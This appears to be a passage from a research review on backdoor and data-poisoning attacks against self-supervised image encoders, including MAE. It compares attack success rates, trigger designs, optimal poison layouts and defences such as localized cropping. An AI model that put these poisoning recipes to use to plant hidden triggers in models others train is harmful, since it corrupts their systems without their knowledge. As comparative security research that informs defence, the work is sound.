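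Repeated patches fall between a small local trigger and one that covers the entire image. Zhuang, Xia and Li (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Backdoor Attacks on Masked Autoencoders*, compared local and global triggers by poisoning MAE's pretraining data and testing the encoders on later tasks. They found that global triggers made the encoder easier to attack than local ones did. Patch size and how strongly the attacker blended the trigger into the image also had a large effect.

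This agrees with Shen and colleagues' finding that several large patches work and one patch mostly doesn't. The study's abstract gives the direction of these effects but no success rates, so it doesn't show how vulnerable MAE is to a global trigger compared with SimCLR or BYOL. The agreement still matters because it comes from a second group and doesn't depend on the particular colored patches.

Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) cover MAE, SimCLR, MoCo v3 and BYOL in *ASSET*, a paper on finding poisoned training data. They note that older triggers, borrowed from attacks on supervised learning, do no better than guessing on CIFAR-10. Their attack success rate is below 10% even when the attacker poisons half of the target class. A low success rate for MAE under such weak attacks would not distinguish it from the other methods.

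### Other forms of masked-image modeling

Other masked-prediction methods include SimMIM, which predicts pixels like MAE but uses a simpler decoder; BEiT, which predicts codes from a tokenizer; and I-JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden regions. Searches found no study that poisons the pretraining data of any of these three. They may not all behave like MAE, since MAE and CAE differed in Shen and colleagues' tests.

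Newer attack studies have often extended their tests to other joint-embedding methods instead. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024) describes an attacker who has no labels and must find similar images by clustering them or comparing their features. Its main experiments use SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and Barlow Twins, a joint-embedding method without negative pairs. It also tests MoCo v3 and DINO on ImageNet-100, so at least one study has poisoned DINO's pretraining data. The earlier searches for such work did not find this study.

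In the published evidence, an attacker who pastes one small patch on each picture of a class gets only a weak backdoor in MAE, and fine-tuning on clean data probably weakens it further. This limited resistance doesn't justify treating MAE as safe on unchecked pictures, because the attacker can repeat the trigger, enlarge it or spread it across the image.

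## Does the comparison change when the poison carries no trigger?

The comparison changes, most clearly for BYOL. The plain patch worked better against BYOL than against MoCo v2 in three ImageNet-100 experiments, but BYOL usually keeps the most accuracy when an attacker uses faint noise to ruin the encoder.

Without a trigger, an attacker can try either to ruin the encoder, so that classifiers built on it get ordinary pictures wrong, or to have one particular, unaltered picture misclassified. Almost all the evidence on both aims concerns SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam.

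### Noise that ruins the encoder

Much of this research aims to protect data. People who publish photographs can add noise too faint to see, so that anyone who trains on the pictures without permission gets a model that performs poorly. Researchers call these pictures unlearnable examples.

Most early trigger-free methods targeted supervised learning. They add noise that differs from class to class, so a network can predict the labels without learning what the pictures show. This is much less effective when pretraining uses no labels. In *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, He, Zha and Katabi (2022) tested one such method, Adversarial Poisoning, on CIFAR-10. It reduced a supervised network's accuracy to 8.7%, but SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL still reached 79% to 82%, compared with about 92% on clean data.

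Their own attack, Contrastive Poisoning, fits the noise to the pretraining loss instead:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta;\ \{x_i + \delta(x_i)\}\big)\right], \qquad \lVert \delta(x_i) \rVert_\infty \le 8/255$$

Here *f* is an encoder with weights θ, δ(*x*) is the noise added to image *x*, and the limit lets each color value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker alternates between training the encoder for a few steps and adjusting the noise, both to reduce the loss.

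The attacker lowers the victim's loss by adding noise that makes the pretraining task so easy that the encoder can do well without learning about the content of the pictures. After training on poisoned data with SimCLR, the encoder had learned to match the noise. It gave two views of a poisoned image almost identical features, while the features of two views of a clean image could be far apart.

By default, the attacker perturbs every training image. Sample-wise noise is different for each image. Class-wise noise is the same for all images of a class, so the attacker has to know the classes to use it. The table gives the accuracy (%) of a linear probe trained on clean labeled images. In each column, the attacker made the noise with the victim's own pretraining method.

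| Dataset | Noise | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sample-wise | 44.9 | 55.1 | 59.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Class-wise | 68.0 | 61.9 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 63.6 | 65.2 | 65.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Sample-wise | 19.9 | 21.8 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Class-wise | 34.7 | 41.9 | 39.2 |

Random noise of the same strength cost only one or two points on CIFAR-10, so the damage comes from the noise's design.

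Hao He and colleagues conclude that MoCo v2 and BYOL are more robust than SimCLR because they use a momentum encoder, a slowly updated copy of the network. With a momentum encoder, the noise has to make two different networks produce similar outputs for two views of an image. The results for sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation, but class-wise noise on the same dataset reverses the order. On CIFAR-100, MoCo v2 was barely more robust than SimCLR under sample-wise noise.

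The attacker's technique also affects how robust the momentum encoder looks. When the researchers optimized the sample-wise noise through only one of the two networks, MoCo v2 kept 74.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and BYOL kept 79.9%. Optimizing it through both networks reduced these figures to 55.1% and 59.6%. A better attack might close the remaining gap to SimCLR.

### Noise made against one method and used on another

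An attacker often won't know which method the victim uses. Hao He and colleagues therefore made noise with each of the three methods and tested each kind on all three. The table gives the remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

| Noise | Made with | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-wise | SimCLR | 44.9 | 82.0 | 85.4 |
| Sample-wise | MoCo v2 | 54.9 | 55.1 | 71.1 |
| Sample-wise | BYOL | 65.1 | 64.2 | 59.6 |
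| Class-wise | SimCLR | 68.0 | 68.4 | 67.2 |
| Class-wise | MoCo v2 | 60.9 | 61.9 | 59.5 |
| Class-wise | BYOL | 60.7 | 61.8 | 56.9 |

All three methods are vulnerable to class-wise noise. Their accuracies ended up within five points of each other regardless of which method was used to generate the noise. BYOL was the most affected each time, but by a margin of less than four points.

Sample-wise noise can be much more specific to the method used to make it. With noise made using SimCLR, SimCLR lost 47 points, while MoCo v2 lost only 10 and BYOL only 7. But noise made using MoCo v2 harmed SimCLR as much as it harmed MoCo v2. A momentum encoder therefore seems to protect mainly against noise that the attacker optimized without one.

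### Four methods under the same conditions

In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) added SimSiam to the comparison and compared 13 kinds of noise on CIFAR-10. They trained all four methods for 1,000 epochs with the same network, batch size and type of optimizer. The encoders trained on clean data had nearly equal accuracy, so BYOL did not have the large lead that complicates the patch-trigger results.

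The table gives percent accuracy for six of the 13. Three are versions of Contrastive Poisoning. The other three come from *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which added a term that makes the noise easy to separate by class, so that it also works against supervised learning.

| Attack | Made with | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
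| Contrastive Poisoning | SimCLR | 38.7 | 69.3 | 79.5 | 29.2 |
| Contrastive Poisoning | MoCo | 53.7 | 47.9 | 56.8 | 47.1 |
| Contrastive Poisoning | BYOL | 39.3 | 32.7 | 41.8 | 37.9 |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | SimCLR | 48.1 | 71.2 | 79.5 | 39.0 |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | MoCo | 57.2 | 51.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | SimSiam | 82.5 | 80.7 | 84.3 | 81.8 |

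BYOL kept the highest accuracy in all six cases and in 12 of the 13 overall, though often by only two or three points. On CIFAR-100 it came first in 7 of 12 cases.

The use of negative pairs can't explain these results, because BYOL and SimSiam both train without them, yet Contrastive Poisoning made with SimCLR left BYOL at 79.5% accuracy and SimSiam at 29.2%. The use of a momentum encoder explains this case better, since MoCo and BYOL, which have one, resisted the noise made with SimCLR far better than SimCLR and SimSiam, which don't. But a momentum encoder doesn't protect against the poison in general, as MoCo had the lowest accuracy of the four methods in three of the six cases.

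The two studies' results conflict for noise made with BYOL, which hurt BYOL the most in Hao He and colleagues' test and the least in Wang and colleagues' test. The two tests may have used different kinds of noise. Wang and colleagues say they focus on sample-wise noise, but their BYOL noise seems to have been class-wise, because on CIFAR-10 it also reduced a supervised network to 11% accuracy, while the Contrastive Poisoning noise made with SimCLR or MoCo left the network at 94.5%.

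Wang and colleagues also trained the linear probe on poisoned images, whereas Hao He and colleagues used clean ones. When Wang and colleagues tried both on SimCLR, the choice made little difference for the two attacks in the table but mattered much more for noise designed with a supervised network. Such noise leaves useful information in the features, which a probe trained on clean images can still use. This probably explains why Adversarial Poisoning reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 41.5% or 48.4%, depending on the version, in Wang and colleagues' main tests, but only to 81.5% in the earlier study. Customers who train on their own clean labels should expect the smaller loss of accuracy.

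The same caution applies to the largest drops in accuracy, which were on ImageNet-100. One of Wang and colleagues' own attacks reduced the accuracy of all four methods from above 60% to between 4.7% and 7.5%. Another left MoCo at 14.5% and BYOL at 24.8%. BYOL kept the most accuracy under both attacks. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues tested seven kinds of noise in *Exploiting Supervised Poison Vulnerability to Strengthen Self-Supervised Defense* (2024), mainly with SimCLR as the self-supervised method. They also found a larger loss of accuracy on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10.

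### How much of the data the attacker must control

A patch trigger can work when the attacker alters 0.5% of the images. An attacker who uses noise to ruin the encoder has to alter far more of them. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) also draws this contrast.

Hao He and colleagues varied the share of CIFAR-10 training pictures that carried sample-wise noise against SimCLR. Accuracy was 44.9% when all the pictures were perturbed, 59.1% when 90% were, 72.2% when 80% were and 83.7% when half were. With 20% perturbed, accuracy was 88.1%, about the same as when they left those pictures out (87.9%). At that level, the noise made the perturbed pictures useless for training but did no further harm.

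Someone who plants a few images on the web therefore can't ruin an encoder this way, but a hospital that publishes its own collection of scans could, because it controls all the data.

The victim may be able to undo a triggerless attack by cleaning the poisoned images. In *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security*, Jiang, Diao and colleagues (2023) cleaned poisoned CIFAR-10 images with a diffusion model, an image generator that can remove noise. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 86.6% for SimCLR and from 59.6% to 85.7% for BYOL, leaving almost no difference between the two methods.

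### The lack of tests on MAE and DINO

Nobody appears to have tested unlearnable examples as pretraining data for MAE or DINO. Recent work has instead studied clean encoders, with the noise added to the labeled images of the later task. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that a pretrained model's existing features let it learn the task despite the noise. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) presents noise intended to work even on models that start from pretrained weights.

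Contrastive Poisoning might fail against MAE, because the noise gives the encoder an easy way to match two views and MAE doesn't match views. An attacker could still try to design noise for MAE, for example by making the noise in each patch encode what the neighboring patches look like, so that the network could fill in hidden patches without learning to recognize objects. For DINO, the obvious first test would be noise made with BYOL, the most similar of these methods. These are inferences from the methods' designs.

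The CUDA attack blurs all pictures of a class with the same randomly generated filter. It would allow a more even comparison because it doesn't optimize its noise against any pretraining method. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (Huang, Styborski et al., 2024) compared eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that only CUDA and Contrastive Poisoning did much harm to self-supervised learning. CUDA still left accuracy at around 70%.

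### Making one chosen picture misclassified

For the second aim, the attacker picks a single picture, such as a photograph of a particular stop sign, and wants later classifiers to misclassify it. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) does this much as Noisy Alignment does, but without a trigger, so nobody has to alter the chosen picture afterward. The attacker joins the chosen picture to a picture of the target class, side by side or one above the other, and adds many such combinations to the pretraining data. When pretraining matches random crops of these combinations, the encoder learns to give the two pictures similar features.

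Liu and colleagues tested the attack on SimCLR and MoCo. They poisoned 1% of the pretraining data (500 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 small pictures). They then trained a classifier on clean STL10 images. Each of the ten trials used one randomly chosen picture and one wrong class.

| Pretraining data | SimCLR | MoCo |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
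| Tiny-ImageNet | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

With a clean encoder, the classifier misclassified about 28% of STL10 pictures. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign a given picture to the attacker's chosen class only about 3% of the time. The attack therefore works on both methods.

The results don't show which of the two is more vulnerable, because the order changes with the dataset and the differences are only one or two trials. The choice of target class matters far more. In a separate test on SimCLR, the attack succeeded every time for most target classes but only one time in nine for "dog".

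Liu and colleagues did not test PoisonedEncoder on BYOL, SimSiam, DINO or MAE. BYOL and SimSiam are probably vulnerable, since Noisy Alignment succeeded against both. Without random cropping, PoisonedEncoder worked on SimCLR in only one trial in ten, but accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell from about 72% to 39%. The attack would have to work differently against MAE, perhaps by training the encoder to reconstruct one half of a joined picture from the other.

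## Why would matching two views of an image teach a model the trigger?

Matching views rewards an encoder for recognizing the trigger and can also give the trigger features like those of the target class. This explains why poisoning works on joint-embedding methods with and without negative pairs, but not which of these methods is most vulnerable or how MAE, which doesn't match views, acquires a backdoor.

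### The trigger as the easiest thing to match

A joint-embedding method trains an encoder to give two random crops of a Rottweiler similar features, even if one shows the head and the other a hind leg. The trigger patch looks almost the same in every crop that contains it, so Saha and colleagues suggest that the encoder can lower its loss by learning to detect the patch very well. Because the patch appears only on Rottweilers, the encoder learns to associate it with them. At test time, the patch alone is then enough for an image to be classified as a Rottweiler.

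The attack works only if the patch produces features that ordinary Rottweilers also produce. A patch detector alone isn't enough, because the classifier trains on clean labeled images and so can't learn that the patch means "Rottweiler". Saha and colleagues checked for this overlap by projecting the features of 500 clean test images and 50 triggered ones onto a plane. With a poisoned MoCo v2 encoder, the triggered images lay close to the target class, while with a clean encoder they were scattered among all the classes. BYOL and MSF showed the same pattern.

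The idea that the patch is an especially easy feature has less support. If it were, the loss on poisoned images should fall faster than the loss on clean ones. This does happen in supervised learning, where the loss on some kinds of poisoned images drops to zero within a few epochs. But Li and colleagues (2023) found that with SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo, the two losses fell at about the same rate, although the loss on poisoned images was slightly lower for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100.

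This evidence is indirect, because their main results for these three methods use a frequency trigger instead of a patch. A contrastive loss could also hide a head start in learning the trigger, because SimCLR and MoCo have to tell each poisoned image apart from the others in the batch or queue, and a trigger they all share doesn't help with that. BYOL has no such requirement, so its result is stronger evidence against the idea.

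### How the loss could tie the trigger to the class

The hypothesis of Saha and colleagues doesn't specify how the loss brings the features of the patch and the dog together. In their 2022 paper on CTRL, the frequency-trigger attack, Li and colleagues offer a derivation. Let *x* be a clean image of the target class, *r* the trigger and *x*₊ a second view of *x*. They assume that the features of the triggered image *x*∗ are a weighted average of the features of its two ingredients:

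$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)$$

The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the trigger shows in the features. Pretraining tries to make the features of two views of *x*∗ as similar as possible. Write *c* and *c*′ for the features of the clean image in the two views, and *t* and *t*′ for the features of the trigger. The inner product *s* of the two triggered views is then

$$s = \underbrace{(1-\alpha)^2\, c \cdot c'}_{\text{class with class}} + \underbrace{\alpha^2\, t \cdot t'}_{\text{trigger with trigger}} + \underbrace{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,(c \cdot t' + t \cdot c')}_{\text{trigger with class}}$$

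The "trigger with trigger" term rewards the detector that Saha and colleagues describe. The "trigger with class" term creates the backdoor, because the encoder can increase it only by giving the trigger and the target class similar features. Li and colleagues call this effect entanglement.

They turn it into a guarantee with two further assumptions. One is that training has nearly succeeded, so that two views of any image have an inner product of at least 1 − ε, where ε is small, and that the trigger survives cropping and recoloring unchanged. Since the first two inner products on the right can't exceed 1, the cross term has to make up the remainder:

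$$f(x)^{\mathsf T} f(r) \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

The other assumption is that the encoder spreads its features evenly, so that images of different classes have an average inner product of about zero. Now take an image of another class, such as a goose, and add the trigger. Its average similarity to an image of the target class is then at least

$$\alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

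Suppose α is 0.7 and ε is 0.1. The similarity of the two views has to reach 0.9, but the class and trigger terms can contribute at most 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. The cross term, which can be at most 0.42, must supply the other 0.32, so the trigger and the class have an inner product of at least 0.76. The triggered goose then has a similarity of at least 0.53 to the target class. Under the same assumptions, its similarity to other geese is at most about 0.3, so a classifier would probably choose the target class.

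With the same ε, the bound guarantees a similarity of only 0.04 for a weak trigger (α = 0.1). For a very strong one (α = 0.95), the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. When the trigger dominates the features, the two views already match on the trigger alone, so bringing the class closer to it barely lowers the loss.

### What the measurements confirm

To measure entanglement, Li and colleagues put the trigger on 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images from all ten classes. For each one, they searched a large set of clean, randomly altered views for the 100 with the most similar features and counted how many belonged to the target class. As they made the trigger stronger, the share from the target class rose from 0 to 100% and then gradually fell back to 0.

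The attack success rate (ASR) also rose to 100% and then fell to 0, somewhat later than the entanglement. In supervised learning, the ASR rose to about 100% and stayed there. Supervised training can teach a model to assign the target label to triggered images without making their features resemble those of the target class. In plots of the features, the two groups formed separate clusters.

In this test, the poisoned images and the test images carried triggers of the same strength. When Li and colleagues kept the poisoned images fixed and strengthened only the trigger on the test images, the ASR rose from 36% to 99% and did not decline. The decline in the first test therefore probably occurred because the trigger in the poisoned images was too strong to create the link, which fits the derivation.

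The derivation comes close to assuming its conclusion. It treats features as vectors of length one, but a weighted average of two such vectors has length one only if they point in the same direction. Assuming that triggered images have averaged features and still match almost perfectly therefore nearly requires the two vectors to point in the same direction. If the average is scaled back to length one, as cosine similarity does, two views that show the trigger equally strongly can match perfectly even if the trigger and the class have nothing in common.

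The claim that matching views pulls the trigger and class together is easier to justify when the two views show the trigger to different degrees. If α is 0.8 in one view and 0.2 in the other, and the trigger and class have unrelated features, the cosine similarity of the views is only 0.47. The encoder can raise it by giving the trigger and class similar features. Random crops regularly create such differences when the trigger is a patch, which may fill a quarter of one view and a twentieth of the other. CTRL's pattern covers the whole image but exists only in the color channels. The training recipe turns each view gray with 20% probability, so exactly one view should lose the trigger in about a third of the pairs.

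### Suppressing the rest of the picture

A triggered goose still looks like a goose, and its remaining goose features can keep the classifier from choosing the target class. Chen and colleagues designed Noisy Alignment around this problem. They split the features *v* of a triggered image into a part that points in the same direction as *u*, the features of a target-class image, and a part at right angles to it:

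$$v = (v^{\mathsf T}u)\,u + v_\perp, \qquad \cos(v,u) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \lVert v_\perp \rVert^2}}, \quad a = v^{\mathsf T}u$$

An attacker can raise the cosine similarity by increasing *a*, which adds features of the target class, or by shrinking *v*⊥, which removes the other features the encoder encoded, such as those of the goose and the lake behind it. Chen and colleagues call the first method alignment and the second compression.

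If *v* has length one, these two are the same change, because *a*² and the squared length of *v*⊥ then add up to 1. The distinction is more useful for describing which pictures the attacker needs. The plain patch attack places the trigger only on pictures of the target class, so nothing in pretraining teaches the encoder to ignore a goose when the trigger is present. Noisy Alignment puts the trigger on pictures of other things, so that pretraining matches them with pictures of the target class. In CTRL's terms, this trains the encoder to give the trigger a larger weight whatever else is in the picture.

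In Chen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-100, this raised the ASR over the plain patch by 46 percentage points for SimSiam but by only about one point for BYOL. Compression may matter less for BYOL, or BYOL may already learn to ignore the rest of a triggered picture from the plain patch. The decomposition doesn't predict either outcome.

### Does the trigger have to be in one view or in both?

The most direct test of the view-matching explanation seems to contradict the most successful attacks. Saha and colleagues tested whether the plain patch works because one crop sometimes contains the trigger while the other doesn't. They changed how MoCo v2 made its two views of each poisoned picture, so that one view, chosen at random, came from the picture with the trigger and the other came from its clean version.

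| Pretraining of MoCo v2 | Accuracy on triggered images | False positives | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 47.0% | 23 | 0.5% |
| Normal attack | 42.5% | 461 | 9.3% |
| Trigger in one view only | 47.2% | 52 | 1.1% |
| Trigger in one view only, plus random pictures with the trigger in both views | 47.5% | 47 | 0.9% |

Restricting the trigger to one view almost eliminated the backdoor. In the last row, Saha and colleagues also added the trigger to pictures from random classes, which made up another 0.5% of the data. They wanted the encoder to learn to detect the trigger without tying it to one class, but the attack still failed. They conclude that the attack probably doesn't depend on pairs where only one view contains the trigger.

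CorruptEncoder depends on such pairs. Zhang and colleagues aim for one view to contain only an object of the target class and the other only the trigger and some background. Matching these views directly gives the trigger and the object similar features. They argue that the plain patch attack is weak because both of its views come from a picture of the target class, so pretraining never has to match the trigger with the object.

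They chose the layout of the poisoned pictures to make the desired pairs as likely as possible. If both crops are squares with side *s*, and *S* is the shorter side of the picture, the probability of such a pair is

$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

where *p*₁ is the probability that the first crop lies entirely within the object, and *p*₂ the probability that the second contains the whole trigger and none of the object. The best layout puts the object in a corner of a background about twice as wide as the object, and the trigger in the center of the remaining space. When Zhang and colleagues varied the width of the background, the ASR peaked at the same ratio of two.

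Even this layout rarely produces a perfect pair. If the trigger is a fifth as wide as the object, the formula gives a probability of about 2%, or 4% to 5% if the two views can be swapped. Either a small number of perfect pairs is enough to create the backdoor, or imperfect pairs also contribute.

Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on MoCo v2 with 650 poisoned pictures each, averaging three runs. CorruptEncoder used only three pictures of the target class, cutting out the object and pasting it onto many different scenes. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, for four later tasks. Without poisoning, the ASR was at most 1.5%.

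| Later task | Plain patch | CTRL | PoisonedEncoder | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 ImageNet classes used in pretraining | 5.5 | 28.8 | 76.7 | 96.2 |
| 100 other ImageNet classes | 14.3 | 20.5 | 53.2 | 89.9 |
| Pet breeds | 4.6 | 35.4 | 45.8 | 72.1 |
| Flowers | 1.0 | 18.0 | 44.4 | 89.0 |

The 96.2% is also evidence against the suggestion by Dai and colleagues that CorruptEncoder needs the target class to be missing from the pretraining data. But CorruptEncoder's large lead over the plain patch fell to only four points when Chen and colleagues ran both attacks on MoCo v2.

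### Reconciling the two results

The two results are compatible because what the paired views have in common is different in each case. In the test by Saha and colleagues, both views show the same Rottweiler, so the encoder can match them by recognizing the dog and ignoring the patch. Ignoring the patch also lowers the loss, since the patch is the main difference between the views. In a successful CorruptEncoder pair, one view has no dog, so the encoder can't use the dog to match them.

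Chen and colleagues make a similar argument in terms of information, although they don't apply it to the test by Saha and colleagues. The ideal pair for an attacker has the trigger in one view and the target object in the other, and the views otherwise have nothing in common. If they do share something else, the encoder can use it to match the views without learning the link between trigger and object. This is also a reason to paste the object onto many different scenes, because with a single background the encoder could match the views by learning the scene.

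The experiment in which Chen and colleagues controlled the training batches supports this explanation. The trigger was again in only one view, but the two views came from different pictures. MoCo v2's ASR was 97.3%, compared with 1.1% in Saha and colleagues' one-view test. The setups differ in other ways, and even the plain patch was several times more effective in Chen and colleagues' experiments. But a gap this large suggests that the rest of the picture matters more than whether the trigger is in one view or both.

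The plain patch attack probably works less directly. When both views contain the patch but show different parts of the dog, the patch helps match them, so training encourages the encoder to represent it. Other pairs show the patch and the dog in different proportions, which draws the patch's features and the dog's together. The one-view test removed the pairs that make the patch useful for matching. Adding random triggered pictures restored such pairs but also tied the patch to every class, so we can't tell from the last row of the table whether a detector and one-view pairs would be enough together.

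A cleaner test would keep the trigger in one view and vary only how much of the dog is visible there. If this explanation is correct, the backdoor should get stronger as less of the dog is visible.

### What the explanation predicts for each method

CTRL's cross term does not require negative pairs, so BYOL and SimSiam, which train without them, should be vulnerable. Repeated experiments have confirmed that they are. By the same reasoning, DINO should be vulnerable too. The low false-positive counts for Jigsaw and RotNet also fit this explanation, as far as the counts can be trusted.

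The explanation is much worse at ranking the methods that match views. CTRL's lower bound on similarity rises as ε shrinks, so an encoder that matches views more closely should be easier to attack. With α at 0.7, the guaranteed similarity is 0.53 if ε is 0.1 but only 0.2 if ε is 0.3. This might help explain BYOL's vulnerability to the plain patch, because its loss rewards only matching. But SimSiam has nearly the same loss and often a very different ASR, and Li and colleagues treat ε as a constant instead of measuring it for each method.

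MSF's result is also hard to explain. MSF pulls each view toward similar images, which can include Rottweilers without the trigger. This should link the trigger to the class more directly than BYOL does, yet MSF had fewer false positives on average.

Sun and colleagues suggest that negative pairs can destroy the association between trigger and class by spreading features out, and they designed BLTO's triggers to survive this. Chen and colleagues offer the same explanation for why CorruptEncoder tends to become less effective late in training. But they saw this decline with BYOL, which uses no negative pairs, as well as with MoCo v2, so pushing negative pairs apart can't be the whole cause.

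### What reconstruction could learn instead

MAE's loss compares pixels, so it has no cross term. Poisoning can still give MAE a backdoor, especially when each picture contains nine copies of the trigger. Shen and colleagues expect the encoder to learn the trigger as part of the target class, but they don't show how reconstruction would cause this.

The trigger could help the encoder predict the class. If only airplanes carry the trigger, seeing it indicates that the hidden parts of the picture probably contain wings or sky. An encoder that uses this clue would give a triggered goose some of the features that help the decoder draw an airplane. However, the trigger helps little when other visible patches already show the airplane. The attack fails for a similar reason when two views share a dog, because the model can match them by the dog instead of the trigger.

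The class could also help the encoder predict the trigger. If most airplane pictures carry the patch, the encoder's features for a visible wing might also encode that patches are likely nearby. A classifier trained on clean airplanes could then use that information to recognize airplanes, and a goose with the trigger would produce it too. Predicting a single small patch at a random position hardly improves the reconstruction. Nine patches cover far more of the picture, so predicting them helps much more, and they leave less of the airplane visible. Both routes would therefore favor the attack with nine copies.

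Some theory supports such a link. *How Mask Matters* (2022) proves that MAE's loss can't be small unless a certain matching loss between the visible and hidden parts of a picture is also small. It then connects different pictures through their hidden parts. If two visible parts could both belong with the same hidden part, they act as an implicit positive pair, and reconstruction draws their features together. *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (2026) extends the argument to masked pretraining in general.

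If this theory applies to poisoned pictures, copies of a trigger would make their hidden parts more alike and so create more implicit pairs. This makes a backdoor in MAE less surprising, but the theory concerns ordinary data. It doesn't predict how strongly a small shared patch would connect two otherwise different pictures, or how well a backdoor would work.

Masking, which Shen and colleagues say makes a single trigger weak, can be only part of the reason. On an uncropped picture, a 50 × 50 pixel trigger nearly always touches 16 of MAE's 196 patches. MAE hides 75% of the patches, but it hides all 16 of these only about 1% of the time. The encoder therefore usually receives a few pieces of the trigger, and the model may be able to reconstruct the rest from their colors without using the airplane.

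Some colored patches worked as triggers on MAE where a white square failed. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that a colorful trigger worked better than a white or purple one when they attacked MoCo v2 with CorruptEncoder. They attribute this to the colorful trigger being rarer in the training pictures. White areas appear in many classes, so they are little help in identifying a picture's class. A distinctive trigger may therefore help an attacker whether pretraining matches views or reconstructs pixels.

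Researchers could test the first route directly by giving a poisoned MAE only the patches that contain the trigger and looking at what its decoder reconstructs. If the reconstruction contained parts of an airplane, the encoder would have learned to predict the class from the trigger. If it contained only more copies of the trigger, the link between the trigger and the class would have to arise in some other way.

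## How much of the difference comes from cropping, blurring, mixing and masking?

Some of the apparent differences between pretraining methods come from how each training recipe alters images. When Chen and colleagues removed blurring from SimCLR's recipe, CTRL's attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 rose from 22.0% to 81.1%. That increase is larger than any gap they found between two methods under the same attack. Masking is a much weaker explanation for MAE's resistance to a single patch, because it almost never hides the whole trigger.

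### What each recipe does to a picture

| Recipe | Cropping | Color changes | Blurring | What the loss compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, original | Random | Yes | Yes | Two views |
| MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam, as Chen and colleagues trained them | Random, at least 20% of the picture | Yes | Half of the views | Two views |
| SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam, as Li and colleagues trained them in 2022 | Random | Yes | No | Two views |
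| DINO | Two large crops and several small ones | Yes | Yes | Several views |
| MAE | Random | No | No | Hidden patches with their prediction |

MAE uses little beyond random crops and mirror images, because the masking already makes its task hard.

Chen and colleagues altered images in almost the same way for MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam. The only difference they list is that they turned 10% of views gray for BYOL and 20% for the other two. The alterations therefore can't explain much of how the three methods ranked in that study. They can matter a great deal when two studies alter images differently, or when one of the methods is MAE.

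### Cropping

CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment both need one crop to contain the trigger and the other to contain the target class. Zhang and colleagues designed the first attack and Chen and colleagues the second, and each group tested what happens when pretraining stops producing such pairs. The table gives their results for MoCo v2, in percent.

| Attack | Change to pretraining | Accuracy on ordinary images | ASR |
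|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptEncoder | None | 61.2 | 89.9 |
| CorruptEncoder | Crops chosen around the main object | 62.1 | 90.8 |
| CorruptEncoder | Random cropping only, no other alterations | 44.7 | 69.3 |
| CorruptEncoder | No random cropping | 31.1 | 2.0 |
| CorruptEncoder | Both crops kept close together | 56.3 | 0.9 |
| Noisy Alignment | None | 66.1 | 82.3 |
| Noisy Alignment | Every crop covers at least 80% of the picture | 42.9 | 0.5 |
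| Noisy Alignment | No random cropping | 36.1 | 0.9 |

Without random cropping, CorruptEncoder's attack success rate was no higher than on a clean encoder trained the same way (2.2%). But this test alone doesn't prove that the attack depends on cropping, because the encoder also lost half its accuracy, and a poor encoder may fail to learn a backdoor for other reasons.

Two of the other tests make that objection less likely. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the cropping, accuracy fell to 44.7% but the attack success rate (ASR) was still 69.3%, so a large loss of quality doesn't by itself remove the backdoor. When they kept the two crops close together, the ASR fell to 0.9% while accuracy fell by only five points.

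This last change, called localized cropping, takes the first crop as usual, enlarges that region by 20%, and takes the second crop from inside the enlarged region. The two crops then tend to both show the object, both show the trigger, or both show nothing useful to the attacker. The protection disappears quickly as the crops move apart. The ASR was 17.1% with a 30% enlargement and 84.1% with a 50% enlargement, where accuracy had recovered to 61.0%.

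Noisy Alignment fails when every crop covers at least 80% of the picture, because a crop that large can't fit inside the half with the target class or the half with the trigger.

These results may not carry over to the plain patch attack. Saha and colleagues' one-view test suggests that this attack works better when both views in a pair carry the trigger, and localized cropping produces more such pairs. Localized cropping could therefore leave the attack intact or even strengthen it, but Zhang and colleagues don't report testing it against the plain patch.

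The effect of cropping on the plain patch also depends on the trigger's position. Li and colleagues pasted a 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10 pictures, either at random positions or always in the lower right corner. The ASR for SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam was between 33% and 53% with random positions, but only between 10.5% and 11.2%, about chance, with the corner patch.

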